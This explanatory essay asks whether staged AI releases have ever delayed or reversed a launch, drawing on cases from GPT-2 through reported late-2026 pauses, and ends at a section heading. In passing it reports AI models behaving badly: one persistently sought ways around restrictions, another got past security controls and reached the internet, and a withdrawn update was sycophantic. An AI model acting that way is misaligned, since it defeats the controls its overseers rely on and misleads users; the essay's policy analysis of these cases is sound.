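# Have Staged AI Releases Ever Stopped or Reversed a Launch?

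## What staged release means and what would count as a halt

Staged release means making an AI model available in planned steps, each reaching more people or offering more capability than the last. A company might let its own staff use a new model for a few weeks, then a few hundred chosen outsiders, then customers on a waiting list, and finally anyone who signs up. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, commonly release their strongest models in roughly this way for safety reasons. They argue that nobody can foresee in a lab everything people will do with a model, so developers should release it to a small group first and use what they learn to decide what a larger group gets.

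Critics doubt the last part. They argue that a company decides to launch for commercial reasons and uses the steps only to justify that decision. When the early steps go well, the facts fit both accounts equally. The accounts differ when an early step reveals a problem, because a sincere developer must then sometimes delay, shrink or cancel the next step. The record of whether any developer has done so runs from OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in 2019 to the hold that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, placed on new general releases in November 2026. The meaning of "staged release" has changed over those seven years, so the record needs careful reading.

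### From larger models to wider access

The May 2019 update to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) defined staged release as "the gradual release of a family of models over time", with a pause after each stage to judge its effects. The family was GPT-2 in four sizes. At each stage OpenAI published the weights (the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run) of a larger size. Each stage therefore released a different, stronger model that the public could keep permanently.

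A year later, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and offered the model through an API, which let customers' software send text to OpenAI's servers and get text back (OpenAI, 2020). At first it accepted only approved customers, and it said that it would "broaden access over time". In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list, and developers in supported countries could sign up and start at once, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021). The stages of this release gave more people access to a model that stayed on OpenAI's servers.

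OpenAI gave three reasons for the API, only one of which was safety. Selling access would pay for research, the models were too large for most other organisations to run, and the company expected to respond to misuse more easily. All three can be true, and that is much of the reason later cases are hard to judge, since API access lets a developer recall a model and also charge for every use.

The meaning of staged release loosened again with "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing systems early and repeatedly to learn from their use. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described it as "gradually putting increasingly capable AI into people's hands", partly so that society can adjust. Each step is a whole generation of products, and there is no final step. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes the company's caution over GPT-2 to an older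 belief that powerful AI would arrive in one jump. OpenAI now argues that if progress is continuous, developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company says it may one day limit a model to trusted users if the risks become unacceptable.

A developer can follow iterative deployment faithfully and never delay a launch, because the lessons go into the next model's safeguards. That may be real learning, but an outsider can't easily distinguish it from shipping on schedule and writing up the lessons afterwards, so the evidence to look for is a changed launch.

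The definition of staged release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) has a related weakness. The paper describes releasing a system gradually over a predetermined amount of time, with intervals for monitoring and research on harms. The intervals are useful only if the findings can change the schedule. Otherwise, the release will continue to the end regardless of what researchers find.

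### Hosted access and published weights

A trained model is in practice a very large file of weights. The developer can publish the file, or keep it and let people use the model over the internet, which is called hosted access. This choice determines what the developer can do when it learns that something has gone wrong.

With hosted access, every request passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, update its filters, close a customer's account or shut the system down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) contrasts these powers with the position of a developer whose weights are public. OpenAI cited as an example its work with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the same groups could have run the models on their own hardware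 without using OpenAI's servers.

Publishing a model's weights ends all of that. People copy the file, change it and pass it on, and according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there is no way to roll back every existing copy or ensure that every copy gets safety updates. Downloaders can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data of their choosing, and so weaken its built-in safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls such safeguards relatively easy to remove. When OpenAI published weights again in 2025, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the models for harm and that OpenAI would have no means of adding protections or revoking access. OpenAI therefore simulated such an attack before release by fine-tuning the larger model for biological,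 chemical and hacking ability.

Developers can still stage a release that includes open weights if they publish the weights last. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to start with hosted or otherwise controlled access and to publish weights only after a sufficient period without substantial harm. The plan depends on keeping the weights secret until then, because a leak leaves no later stage to halt. Stability AI tried a similar approach in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

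Developers don't have complete control over hosted models either, though the gaps are smaller. Customers share logins, and the developer can't take back what the model has already written for them. Businesses that have built products on a model will also object if the developer withdraws it. The developer is able to withdraw a hosted model, but it may not be willing to do so against its own customers' wishes.

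### The usual stages

A stage is one step of access. For a hosted model the usual order is this:

1. Internal use. The developer's employees work with the model, often to write code or do research. Some developers now put a gate even here: Anthropic said in November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI in research on future models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports.
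2. Vetted testers. Outsiders whom the developer has picked, such as security researchers or academics, try to find faults. OpenAI did this in 2019 when it shared the largest GPT-2 models with partners before publishing them.
3. Limited preview. Real customers use the model for their own purposes, under a cap or a waiting list. In GPT-3's preview OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it could go live.
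4. General release. Any customer can use the model.
5. Fewer restrictions. The developer loosens filters, raises usage limits, allows fine-tuning or, more rarely, publishes the weights.

Trusted access, which limits a model's riskier abilities to vetted people or organisations, has no fixed place in this order. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a round-up of vendors' announcements, reports that Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms on the same day. Any customer could buy Claude Fable 5.2, while Claude Mythos 5.2, which had fewer safeguards on hacking and biology, went only to organisations that had passed a verification programme and to some enterprise customers.

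A stage can also widen in ways other than a longer list of users. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release, or whether a component is available at all, from access, or whether people have the resources and skill to use it. A price cut or an easier interface can widen a stage without an announcement that anyone would call a launch.

A small release stage can miss rare misuse. Suppose that one user in 100,000 would try something dangerous. A preview with 500 randomly chosen users has about one chance in 200 of including such a person, and vetting lowers that chance further. A service with a million users would have about ten. A developer can run a preview in good faith, find nothing and then encounter the problem within a week of general release, so an early stage that turns up no problems is weak evidence for either side of the dispute.

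### The four conditions

A halt, in what follows, is any delay, shrinking or cancellation of a later stage. A withdrawal is the taking back of a model or feature that the developer had already released. Halts happen for all sorts of reasons, and one of them shows the strategy working only if it meets four conditions:

1. The developer had planned a later stage.
2. Evidence came from an earlier stage.
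3. The later stage changed.
4. The evidence caused the change.

For a change to count as a halt, the developer's plan must have been visible beforehand, because otherwise no one can tell what the developer gave up. The evidence must be something the developer learned because the earlier stage took place, whether from its own staff using the model, from testers or from customers. The change must affect the date or scope of the later stage, so fixing a fault during the preview and launching on the original day doesn't count. The evidence must also have caused the change, meaning that the later stage would have gone ahead as planned without it. The same conditions apply to a withdrawal, with the model's continued availability in place of the next stage.

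An invented case meets all four criteria. A developer called Norwell announces in March that 200 security firms will get its new model in April and everyone else will get it on 1 June. It also sets a stopping rule, which states in advance what result will prevent the next stage. The June release will wait if testers get working attack code past the safeguards in more than 2 per cent of attempts. In May the testers succeed in 6 per cent of attempts. Norwell postpones general release to September, offers no substitute and loses two large contracts to a rival.

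Suppose instead that the testers report nothing unusual. In the same month, Norwell's own laboratory finishes a biology test that it would have run with or without a preview. The model does alarmingly well, and Norwell postpones to September, as before. The company has acted prudently and delayed a planned stage because of safety evidence, but the preview contributed nothing to that decision. The case therefore does not meet the condition that the evidence come from an earlier stage, though it does support laboratory testing.

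### Signs of cause

Real developers seldom leave evidence as clear as Norwell's. Outsiders mostly have only the company's own account, in a blog post or a system card (the developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards), and have to infer the cause from the circumstances.

The most useful evidence that a delay was a safety halt is a reason stated beforehand. A company with an unfinished product can always call the delay a safety measure after the fact, but it has less room to do so if it named in advance the result that would stop the launch. In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that it planned to publish the full GPT-2 in a few months but that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the model it had just released, "could change this". OpenAI named the sources of evidence but not how much evidence would be enough. Company safety policies are more specific, at least in writing. *Common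 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of such documents, lists two relevant elements they share. One is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards, and the other is a commitment to stop deployment if a model reaches that level before the safeguards are ready. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise asks that decisions to release open weights rest on "concrete, testable safety criteria".

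The cost of a halt is also informative, because a company might have chosen a halt that cost it nothing anyway. But cost is hard to measure. When Anthropic announced its pause on 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote of "costly delays", as Scripps News reports. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, relays his point that six weeks is substantial when the leading American companies are often only months apart. Yet the company's shares jumped on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. They had been trading for only eleven days, so the jump may not mean much. Still, a halt that investors reward is weak evidence that the company sacrificed anything, even if the people who ordered it were sincere.

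Whether a cancellation counts as a halt depends partly on whether the company ships a substitute. If it cancels one model and sells a near-equivalent a few weeks later, the launch has mostly gone ahead under another name, unless the replacement fixed the fault that the early stage exposed. Substitutes are usually available soon. TecAdmin counts eight new models from four companies between 9 and 18 November 2026, two of them from OpenAI on a single day.

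A halt is also better evidence if a safety body recommended it and executives accepted it against their commercial interest than if executives alone announced it. Outsiders rarely see the recommendation, however. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, the company's leadership may approve or reject its recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy decide whether to go ahead, and the decision then goes to the board and a separate trust.

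### Cases that look similar

A developer's tests may stop a model before any release. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its open-weight model about a week before the planned launch. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests and that weights, once out, "can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, who led the research, wrote that "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). No public stage had yet taken place for anyone to learn from.

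Governments also stop models. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was offline, and the Trump administration said it could return once Anthropic had fixed a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, thought this demand was impossible to meet, because the skill that lets a model write secure code also lets it find the holes in insecure code. Because the government set the condition for return, the episode is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done on its own. Such cases may become more common. Mathur reports that Amodei has proposed giving regulators the power to block both commercial releases and internal deployment.

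Companies drop many AI models and products because of money or low demand, not danger. Developers retire old models on a timetable (Anthropic has promised to keep Fable 5.2 until at least 9 November 2027), and a preview that few people use may never become a product. The reason is harder to judge when a company drops something that was both unprofitable and open to abuse, and then cites the abuse. In those cases, it helps to check whether the company had complained of the abuse before the losses became known, and whether it kept selling the same ability in another product.

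## The case that staged release gathers evidence and acts on it

The argument for releasing AI in steps starts from the premise that a developer can test a model for months and still not know what people will do with it. In February 2023, Sam Altman applied this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. His essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that OpenAI should release weaker systems first and learn from running them, so that nobody would later have only "one shot to get it right" with a powerful one.

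He argues that laboratory tests miss things that real use reveals, that small steps keep mistakes small, that a gradual release gives society time to adjust, and that each system shows its makers how to make the next one safe. OpenAI's staff still make this case. Ziad Reslan, who works on product policy there, explained the rationale in January 2026 in Frazier and Reslan's *Scaling Laws* (2026), a podcast episode from the legal publication Lawfare, and took questions about whether the strategy had always worked as intended.

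### What laboratory tests miss

In 2024, OpenAI told the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab." This is easy to believe, because testers are few, know they are testing, and mostly look for problems someone has already thought of.

ChatGPT's launch revealed demand that OpenAI's earlier testing had missed. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that OpenAI had to pay about 200 testers to use ChatGPT before its release, and that overall it didn't look like a product people wanted. OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022 as a "low-key research preview", and so many people came that the login system became a bottleneck. Testing with a small paid group could presumably mislead the company about misuse too.

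OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent case that concerns safety directly. OpenAI had trained a model to work alone for very long periods, and during limited use by its own staff it saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had not caught. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to keep track of its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that can pause the work and that follows a whole session, whereas older controls judged one action at a time. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then gave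 some staff access again.

In this case an early stage exposed a fault, and the developer stopped, made repairs and checked them before going on. But the account is OpenAI's own and the replay was small. The company also gave no planned date for wider release, so outsiders can't tell whether the pause delayed it.

Small releases can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that offline tests and a small user trial both looked good before the company released a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. A defender of staged release therefore has to explain why a given preview was large or long enough to find a particular problem.

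### Small steps and time to adapt

The claim that small steps keep mistakes small is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a flaw harms one user in 1,000 each day and the developer needs ten days to notice and repair it. The flaw would cause about 100 cases of harm in a release to 10,000 users and about 100,000 in a release to 10 million. The developer learns the same thing from either release, but the smaller one does a thousandth of the harm.

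This reasoning suggests that release steps should get smaller as models grow stronger. A speaker from an AI developer reached this conclusion in STVP's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), a recording from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme. The speaker said that developers used to release a major update every couple of years, but would probably need to release in finer increments and watch more closely how people used each one. The speaker admitted that it was "not super obvious to us yet how to do that".

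The arithmetic works for harms that build up case by case and that the developer can see. It is of little use for judging the risk that a single user gets usable help with a weapon, because one such case may be catastrophic and may never appear in the company's logs. Altman acknowledged in his essay that the stakes would rise. He wrote that people could work out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low", and that he expected OpenAI to become more cautious as its systems approached AGI.

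Altman also argued that gradual release gives people, policymakers and institutions time to see what is happening, adapt the economy and pass regulations. OpenAI wrote in its comment to the NTIA that if tests showed a model posed severe risks, the developer might notify infrastructure providers or limit access to the model while others prepared. It compared this to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the people responsible have had time to patch it. An early stage like this gives others time to prepare, and it can fully serve that purpose even if the developer learns nothing and never changes its schedule. That is a good reason to stage a release, but it doesn't support the claim that evidence decides what happens next.

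Releases may also reduce the time they are meant to provide. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that ChatGPT's main effect was as a "starting gun" that brought a lot of money and attention to large language models. If so, each release speeds up the next, both at OpenAI and at its rivals. Altman himself had listed "accelerating an unsafe race" as a possible downside of deployment, so he and Mowshowitz disagree about how large that downside is.

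### The argument from a continuous world

The claim that developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe depends on how AI progresses. OpenAI's March 2025 post on safety describes a "discontinuous" world, in which developers learn little from weak models about the powerful one that suddenly follows, so all they can do is practise by treating the weak models with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says this was its approach to GPT-2, although Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at the company, disputes its account of that release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

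In a "continuous" world, this year's models and attempts to abuse them are a fair guide to next year's. Holding a model back then reduces safety as well as revenue, because the developer loses the lessons it would have learned from releasing it. Whether people think OpenAI was right to launch ChatGPT when it did depends largely on whether they think we live in a continuous world, which is why the company called the launch a "Rorschach test."

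But the argument requires more than a steady rise in ability. Lessons from earlier releases also have to apply to later ones, and a safeguard can fail abruptly while ability climbs smoothly. For example, each model in a series might be slightly better than the last at finding flaws in software, with no jump in scores. The first one good enough to break out of its test environment would still make every precaution that relied on that environment useless at once.

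OpenAI's long-running model was a mild case of this. Its tests suited models that worked on shorter tasks, and they missed what a more persistent model would do. OpenAI concludes that limited deployment is the way to catch such surprises early, which seems fair. But experience with earlier models had not prepared the company for this one. OpenAI accepts the general point, having written in 2025 that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

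Mowshowitz agrees with iterative deployment for present models, given proper precautions, but he counts GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research as plausible jumps. He expects the most important jumps to come later, when safety methods may stop working just as failures become more dangerous. Altman also wrote in his 2023 essay that an AGI that could speed up its own development might cause major changes "surprisingly quickly". The argument from continuity is therefore most convincing for models much like their predecessors, which developers have the least reason to worry about.

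### Why few halts might be expected

Critics complain that launches always go ahead despite this learning. OpenAI denies this. After David Robinson, a former safety employee, criticised its reliance on iterative deployment in October 2026, a spokesperson said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", as The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reported.

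Altman had reserved the same right in his essay. If the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, he wrote, OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". A reader discussing *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* on the Effective Altruism Forum took this to mean that the company was ready to stop. Altman may have meant that, but he didn't say what evidence would show that the balance had shifted or who would decide. He did call for public standards on when a developer should pull a model from use, which suggests he knew these questions were unresolved.

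A better reply is that a sincere developer would seldom need to halt a release, because it tests the model and fixes the faults it finds before outsiders get access. Most previews should therefore turn up nothing alarming, which is a good reason to continue. OpenAI told the NTIA that the absence of significant misuse of GPT-2 gave it the confidence to publish the full model. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, defends that release. He argues that nobody knew beforehand whether the model would do harm, that OpenAI found out while it could still stop, and that the worries look silly now only because the test came out well.

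When a preview reveals a problem, the developer can often deal with it before the next stage. OpenAI says that hosting GPT-3 for several years taught it how people misuse models of that strength and let it reduce risks it discovered only after release. Such lessons lead to added safeguards, but someone who looks only at launch dates will miss them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, describes the company's whole approach as layers of protection: sandboxes for models in research, close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse once customers have access.

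A sincere developer may go many launches without a halt because it can fix most problems in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it launches 20 models, that one preview in five reveals a serious problem, and that it can fix three-quarters of those problems without moving the launch. It should expect one halt in 20 launches, and it has about a 36 per cent chance of having none. A developer that never let evidence interfere with a launch would certainly have none, so a record of 20 launches without a halt favours the cynical account by less than three to one, which isn't much. After 60 launches, the sincere developer's chance of such a record is below 5 per cent, and fixes made in time become a less plausible explanation. The chance would fall faster if stronger models revealed serious problems more often.

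The argument from added safeguards has a different weakness. It could be made about almost any release, since a company may have planned a new filter all along. Some of OpenAI's examples also concern models that were already widely available. For instance, OpenAI did not discover the state-backed hackers during a small early stage, and the discovery did not delay a larger one.

OpenAI could answer that it looks for the gravest dangers in laboratory tests before release. It told the NTIA in 2024 that under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for catastrophic risks, it would not deploy a model it rated "High" or "Critical" unless safeguards brought the risk down to "Medium". If laboratory tests screen out the worst models, few releases will be halted at later stages. This answer is coherent, but it is in tension with the argument for deploying in steps, because that argument holds that laboratory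 tests miss things, and OpenAI relies on those tests to catch the most serious dangers.

### The record this view predicts

If the defenders are right, we should expect developers who find a serious fault at an early stage to delay the next stage until they have a repair that works, even if waiting is expensive. One case of a company knowingly launching on time with a serious fault and no adequate repair would outweigh a dozen uneventful previews.

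An outsider should also be able to trace a new safeguard to something the developer saw at an earlier stage, and the safeguard should be in place before the next stage opens. A safeguard the developer adds after general release may be useful, but it shows only that the company responds to problems, which its critics don't deny.

Altman promised growing caution, and the speaker at Stanford wanted finer steps for stronger models. If staged release works as its defenders describe, previews of the strongest models in 2025 and 2026 should also be longer or more restricted than those of the GPT-3 era, and halts should be more common. If stages became shorter as models became more dangerous, developers would need to show what they had learned that made the shorter stages safe.

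Evidence can also show that a developer has been too careful, so a developer that follows the evidence should sometimes loosen its restrictions early. A company that cared only about sales would also loosen them early, so early loosening does not show which kind of company a developer is.

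## The case that it justifies launches already decided

Critics of staged release mostly accept that developers learn something from each step. They deny that what a developer learns decides whether the next step goes ahead. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Rivals and revenue set the launch date.
2. The developer names no result in advance that would stop the launch.
3. When an early stage goes well, the developer widens access because the model looks safe. When it goes badly, the developer adds a safeguard and widens access anyway.
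4. So nothing that an early stage could reveal would count against the launch, and the strategy cannot fail its own test.

Different critics make different parts of this argument, and some parts are better supported than others. Widening access after bad news isn't suspicious in itself, since a developer that fixes a fault in time should go ahead. The dispute is about faults that would take longer to fix than the schedule allows, in which case critics expect the developer to launch on schedule anyway. Even if they are right, the early stages could still be useful, because a company that would have launched regardless may launch with a better filter.

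### Who sets the date

The best-known evidence about launch dates is an April 2025 Financial Times story. OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a later and stronger model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. A tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* said that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less".

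The length of testing matters because some dangers take time to find. GPT-4's testers discovered dangerous abilities only two months into their work, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, and a week of the same testing would have missed them.

OpenAI answered that it now automates many of its tests, and Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, so the drop from months to days is weaker evidence of poor testing than it seems. But people involved in the testing also complained of too few resources. One demanding test fine-tunes a model for misuse to see how dangerous it could become, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, weaker models. Some tests also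 used checkpoints, which are versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the finished models.

These complaints are about laboratory tests, not previews, but they weaken the reply that OpenAI seldom needs to halt a release because its laboratory tests catch the most serious dangers first. If the launch date determines how long testing lasts, the results are unlikely to change that date.

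The launch of GPT-4o in 2024 is a more direct example. OpenAI reportedly invited people to the launch party before its safety team had run the tests, and a source told the press that "we basically failed at the process". OpenAI could still have called off the launch, and the tests may have found nothing that should have stopped it, but the company had committed itself before it had the evidence.

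Pressure on testing continued into 2026 and affected testers outside the companies. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some said they had days to study a model where they used to have weeks. They often shared a single connection to it, with a usage cap too low for large tests. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, pointed out that companies give this access voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". That dependence makes it hard for testers to insist on a delay.

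Critics also point to the size of the incentives. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. It contrasts the biologists who agreed on limits to DNA research at the 1975 Asilomar conference with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The Boeing case shows that competition can distort a company's judgement, though critics of staged release don't need to allege anything as bad as hiding known faults.

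By November 2026 some of the companies' own employees had similar fears. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies and reported that many employees no longer believed their employers could safely release the strongest internal models. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Researchers and employees who knew what a release would mean said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

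These sources are anonymous and were predicting what executives would do, not describing a launch that had gone ahead against the evidence. The models they worried about were still unreleased because the companies had struggled to make them safe enough, which is some evidence that safety problems can delay a launch. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

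Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that at many points the company has given up revenue, or a large part of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. If so, launch dates do not always depend on rivals and revenue. The claim still needs checking case by case, and it is about the company's choices in general, which may not have resulted from anything learned at an early stage of a release.

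### Who has to prove what

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the company's March 2025 post on safety but objected to its account of GPT-2, a release he had been closely involved in. He said that none of the caution rested on a belief in sudden leaps in AI, that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked the company at the time.

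He worried more about the next decision. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he thought the passage treated concerns as alarmist and required "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone could act on them. Otherwise, he said, the rule was to "just keep shipping".

This choice of rule often decides the outcome, because small previews can miss rare misuse. If a developer would notice any misuse and sees none among 500 randomly chosen users, it can rule out only rates above about one user in 170, at 95 per cent confidence. A service with a million users could still have nearly 6,000 people misusing it. With the same data, a developer that launches unless it sees danger will go ahead, whereas one that waits for evidence of safety will run a bigger preview.

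Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, read OpenAI's document much as Brundage did. He had the impression that the company was offering "potential future justifications" for actions that might not match its past safety standards. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a long-standing critic of the industry, called the approach "an excuse to dump stuff in the real world". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Neither Trager nor Marcus named a launch that the evidence should have stopped, so their criticism concerns what the policy would permit.

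Mowshowitz thought most of the document very good, and he accepts that developers can be far more aggressive with hosted models, because they have better options if something goes wrong. But he says they must use iterative deployment partly "to figure out when to stop". He argues that AI is improving exponentially, so a developer that waits for visible harm will act too late. With invented numbers for illustration, if a harm doubles every four months and a remedy takes a year, the harm will be eight times as large by the time the remedy is ready.

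He adds that launches set a precedent. Once every developer routinely releases models as soon as they are ready, a company that wants to wait has to go against industry practice as well as give up sales.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, found that "staged release" has no precise definition for hosted models, only a general idea of starting narrow and fixing problems as they appear. This makes it harder to hold a company to a staged release. It could admit 300 testers on Monday and everyone else on Friday and still claim to have staged the launch.

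Stein-Perlman doubted that staged release mattered much for a model only slightly better than its predecessors, though he was not calling it a sham. He thought it would be unnecessary at a company that tested well, left a margin for error, resisted jailbreaks and monitored use, but his impression was that no company did all of this very well. For the strongest models, he tentatively suggested that developers at first withhold fine-tuning and powerful scaffolding, which is software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Or they could give these only to trusted users, or to so few people that staff could watch them closely. Outsiders could check whether a company had done most of that.

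### The charge of publicity

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that companies exaggerate the danger of their models and that holding one back is a way to advertise it. OpenAI first faced this criticism in 2019, when it withheld the full GPT-2 but gave selected news outlets limited access to a demonstration.

Researchers were still divided that August, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which had staged the release of its own model, applauded OpenAI's intentions but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staging achieved little because others could easily replicate the work, though it might set a useful precedent. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated the model, argued that withholding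 the model mainly slowed research on detecting fake text.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. On this account OpenAI wanted attention, because a precedent only works if others hear of it. So the publicity doesn't show whether the caution was sincere.

Seven years later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the accusation himself. In April 2026 Anthropic said that it would not release its model Claude Mythos to the public. Altman responded by describing "fear-based marketing" as an effective way to argue that a few companies should keep control of AI, as Index.vn reports, and said that OpenAI would "err on the side of larger releases". Two months later Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with restrictions on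 biology and hacking. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing it because it felt more confident in its safeguards. The timing is consistent both with two months of publicity before a launch and with a launch delayed until the safeguards were ready.

The money at stake has made the charge more serious. In September 2026, before Anthropic's stock market listing, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes told the Associated Press (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026) that the leading companies were building "a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that White House adviser David Sacks and investor Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown arranged by the leaders could lock in their lead. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent after it announced its November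 pause, Nolan reports.

But a company can benefit from caution that it sincerely believes in. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere in his September proposals for regulation, and that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term".

Together, the two complaints let critics explain any outcome cynically, with a launch as greed and a delay as advertising. They fault OpenAI's strategy for being able to explain any outcome, and to avoid the same fault they must say what a sincere halt would look like. A halt meant as publicity should be loud, short and inexpensive. A halt that loses a company major customers, or that the public learns about only through a leak, is much harder to explain as advertising.

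### What a record without halts would prove

Suppose that a developer has a real gate, meaning a check that can stop the next stage, and that it stops one stage in ten. If the stages are independent, the chance of ten in a row without a halt is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and the chance of 30 in a row is about 0.04. Someone who initially thought a real gate and one that never stops a stage were equally likely should therefore be about 74 per cent confident after ten stages without a halt that the gate never stops one, and about 96 per cent confident after 30.

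The rate of one in ten is an assumption, and the chance of a clean record changes a great deal with other rates:

| Stages a real gate would stop | 10 stages | 30 stages | 100 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 0.11 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.35 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 50 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

If a careful developer would stop only one stage in 50, it would more likely than not get through 30 stages without a halt. Someone who began undecided would then be only about 65 per cent confident, after seeing 30 stages without a halt, that the process never stops a launch. Such a record should look damning to critics who think serious faults are common, but not to people who think faults are rare or easy to repair in time, and the record alone can't show which group is right.

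The chance of no halt also depends on whether the rate applies to stages or to models. If one model in ten runs into a halt and each model passes through five stages, thirty stages cover only six models, and the chance of no halt is 0.53, compared with 0.04 if one stage in ten runs into a halt.

Nobody has counted the stages. Some, such as internal use, may leave no public trace, and a preview that grew in three steps could count as one stage or three. The total for a single company could be 10 or 30 depending on who counted.

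Some halts also happen in private. If a trial among a company's own staff goes badly and it abandons a product it never announced, the gate has worked, but outsiders can't tell. Counting only public halts therefore makes developers look worse than they are. If a gate stops one stage in ten but the public hears of only a third of the halts, the chance of seeing no halt in 30 stages is roughly one in three.

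By late 2026 the record included interruptions. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models in September after an internal model got round security controls and reached the internet. Anthropic's pause followed two months later, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, according to Scripps News, so critics can reply that no early stage caused it. One halt that met all four conditions would refute the claim that staged release never stops a launch, however many launches had gone ahead before it. Critics could still argue that staged release stops a launch only when the developer loses little by it.

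## Early stages that led to the next one: GPT-2 and the previews after it

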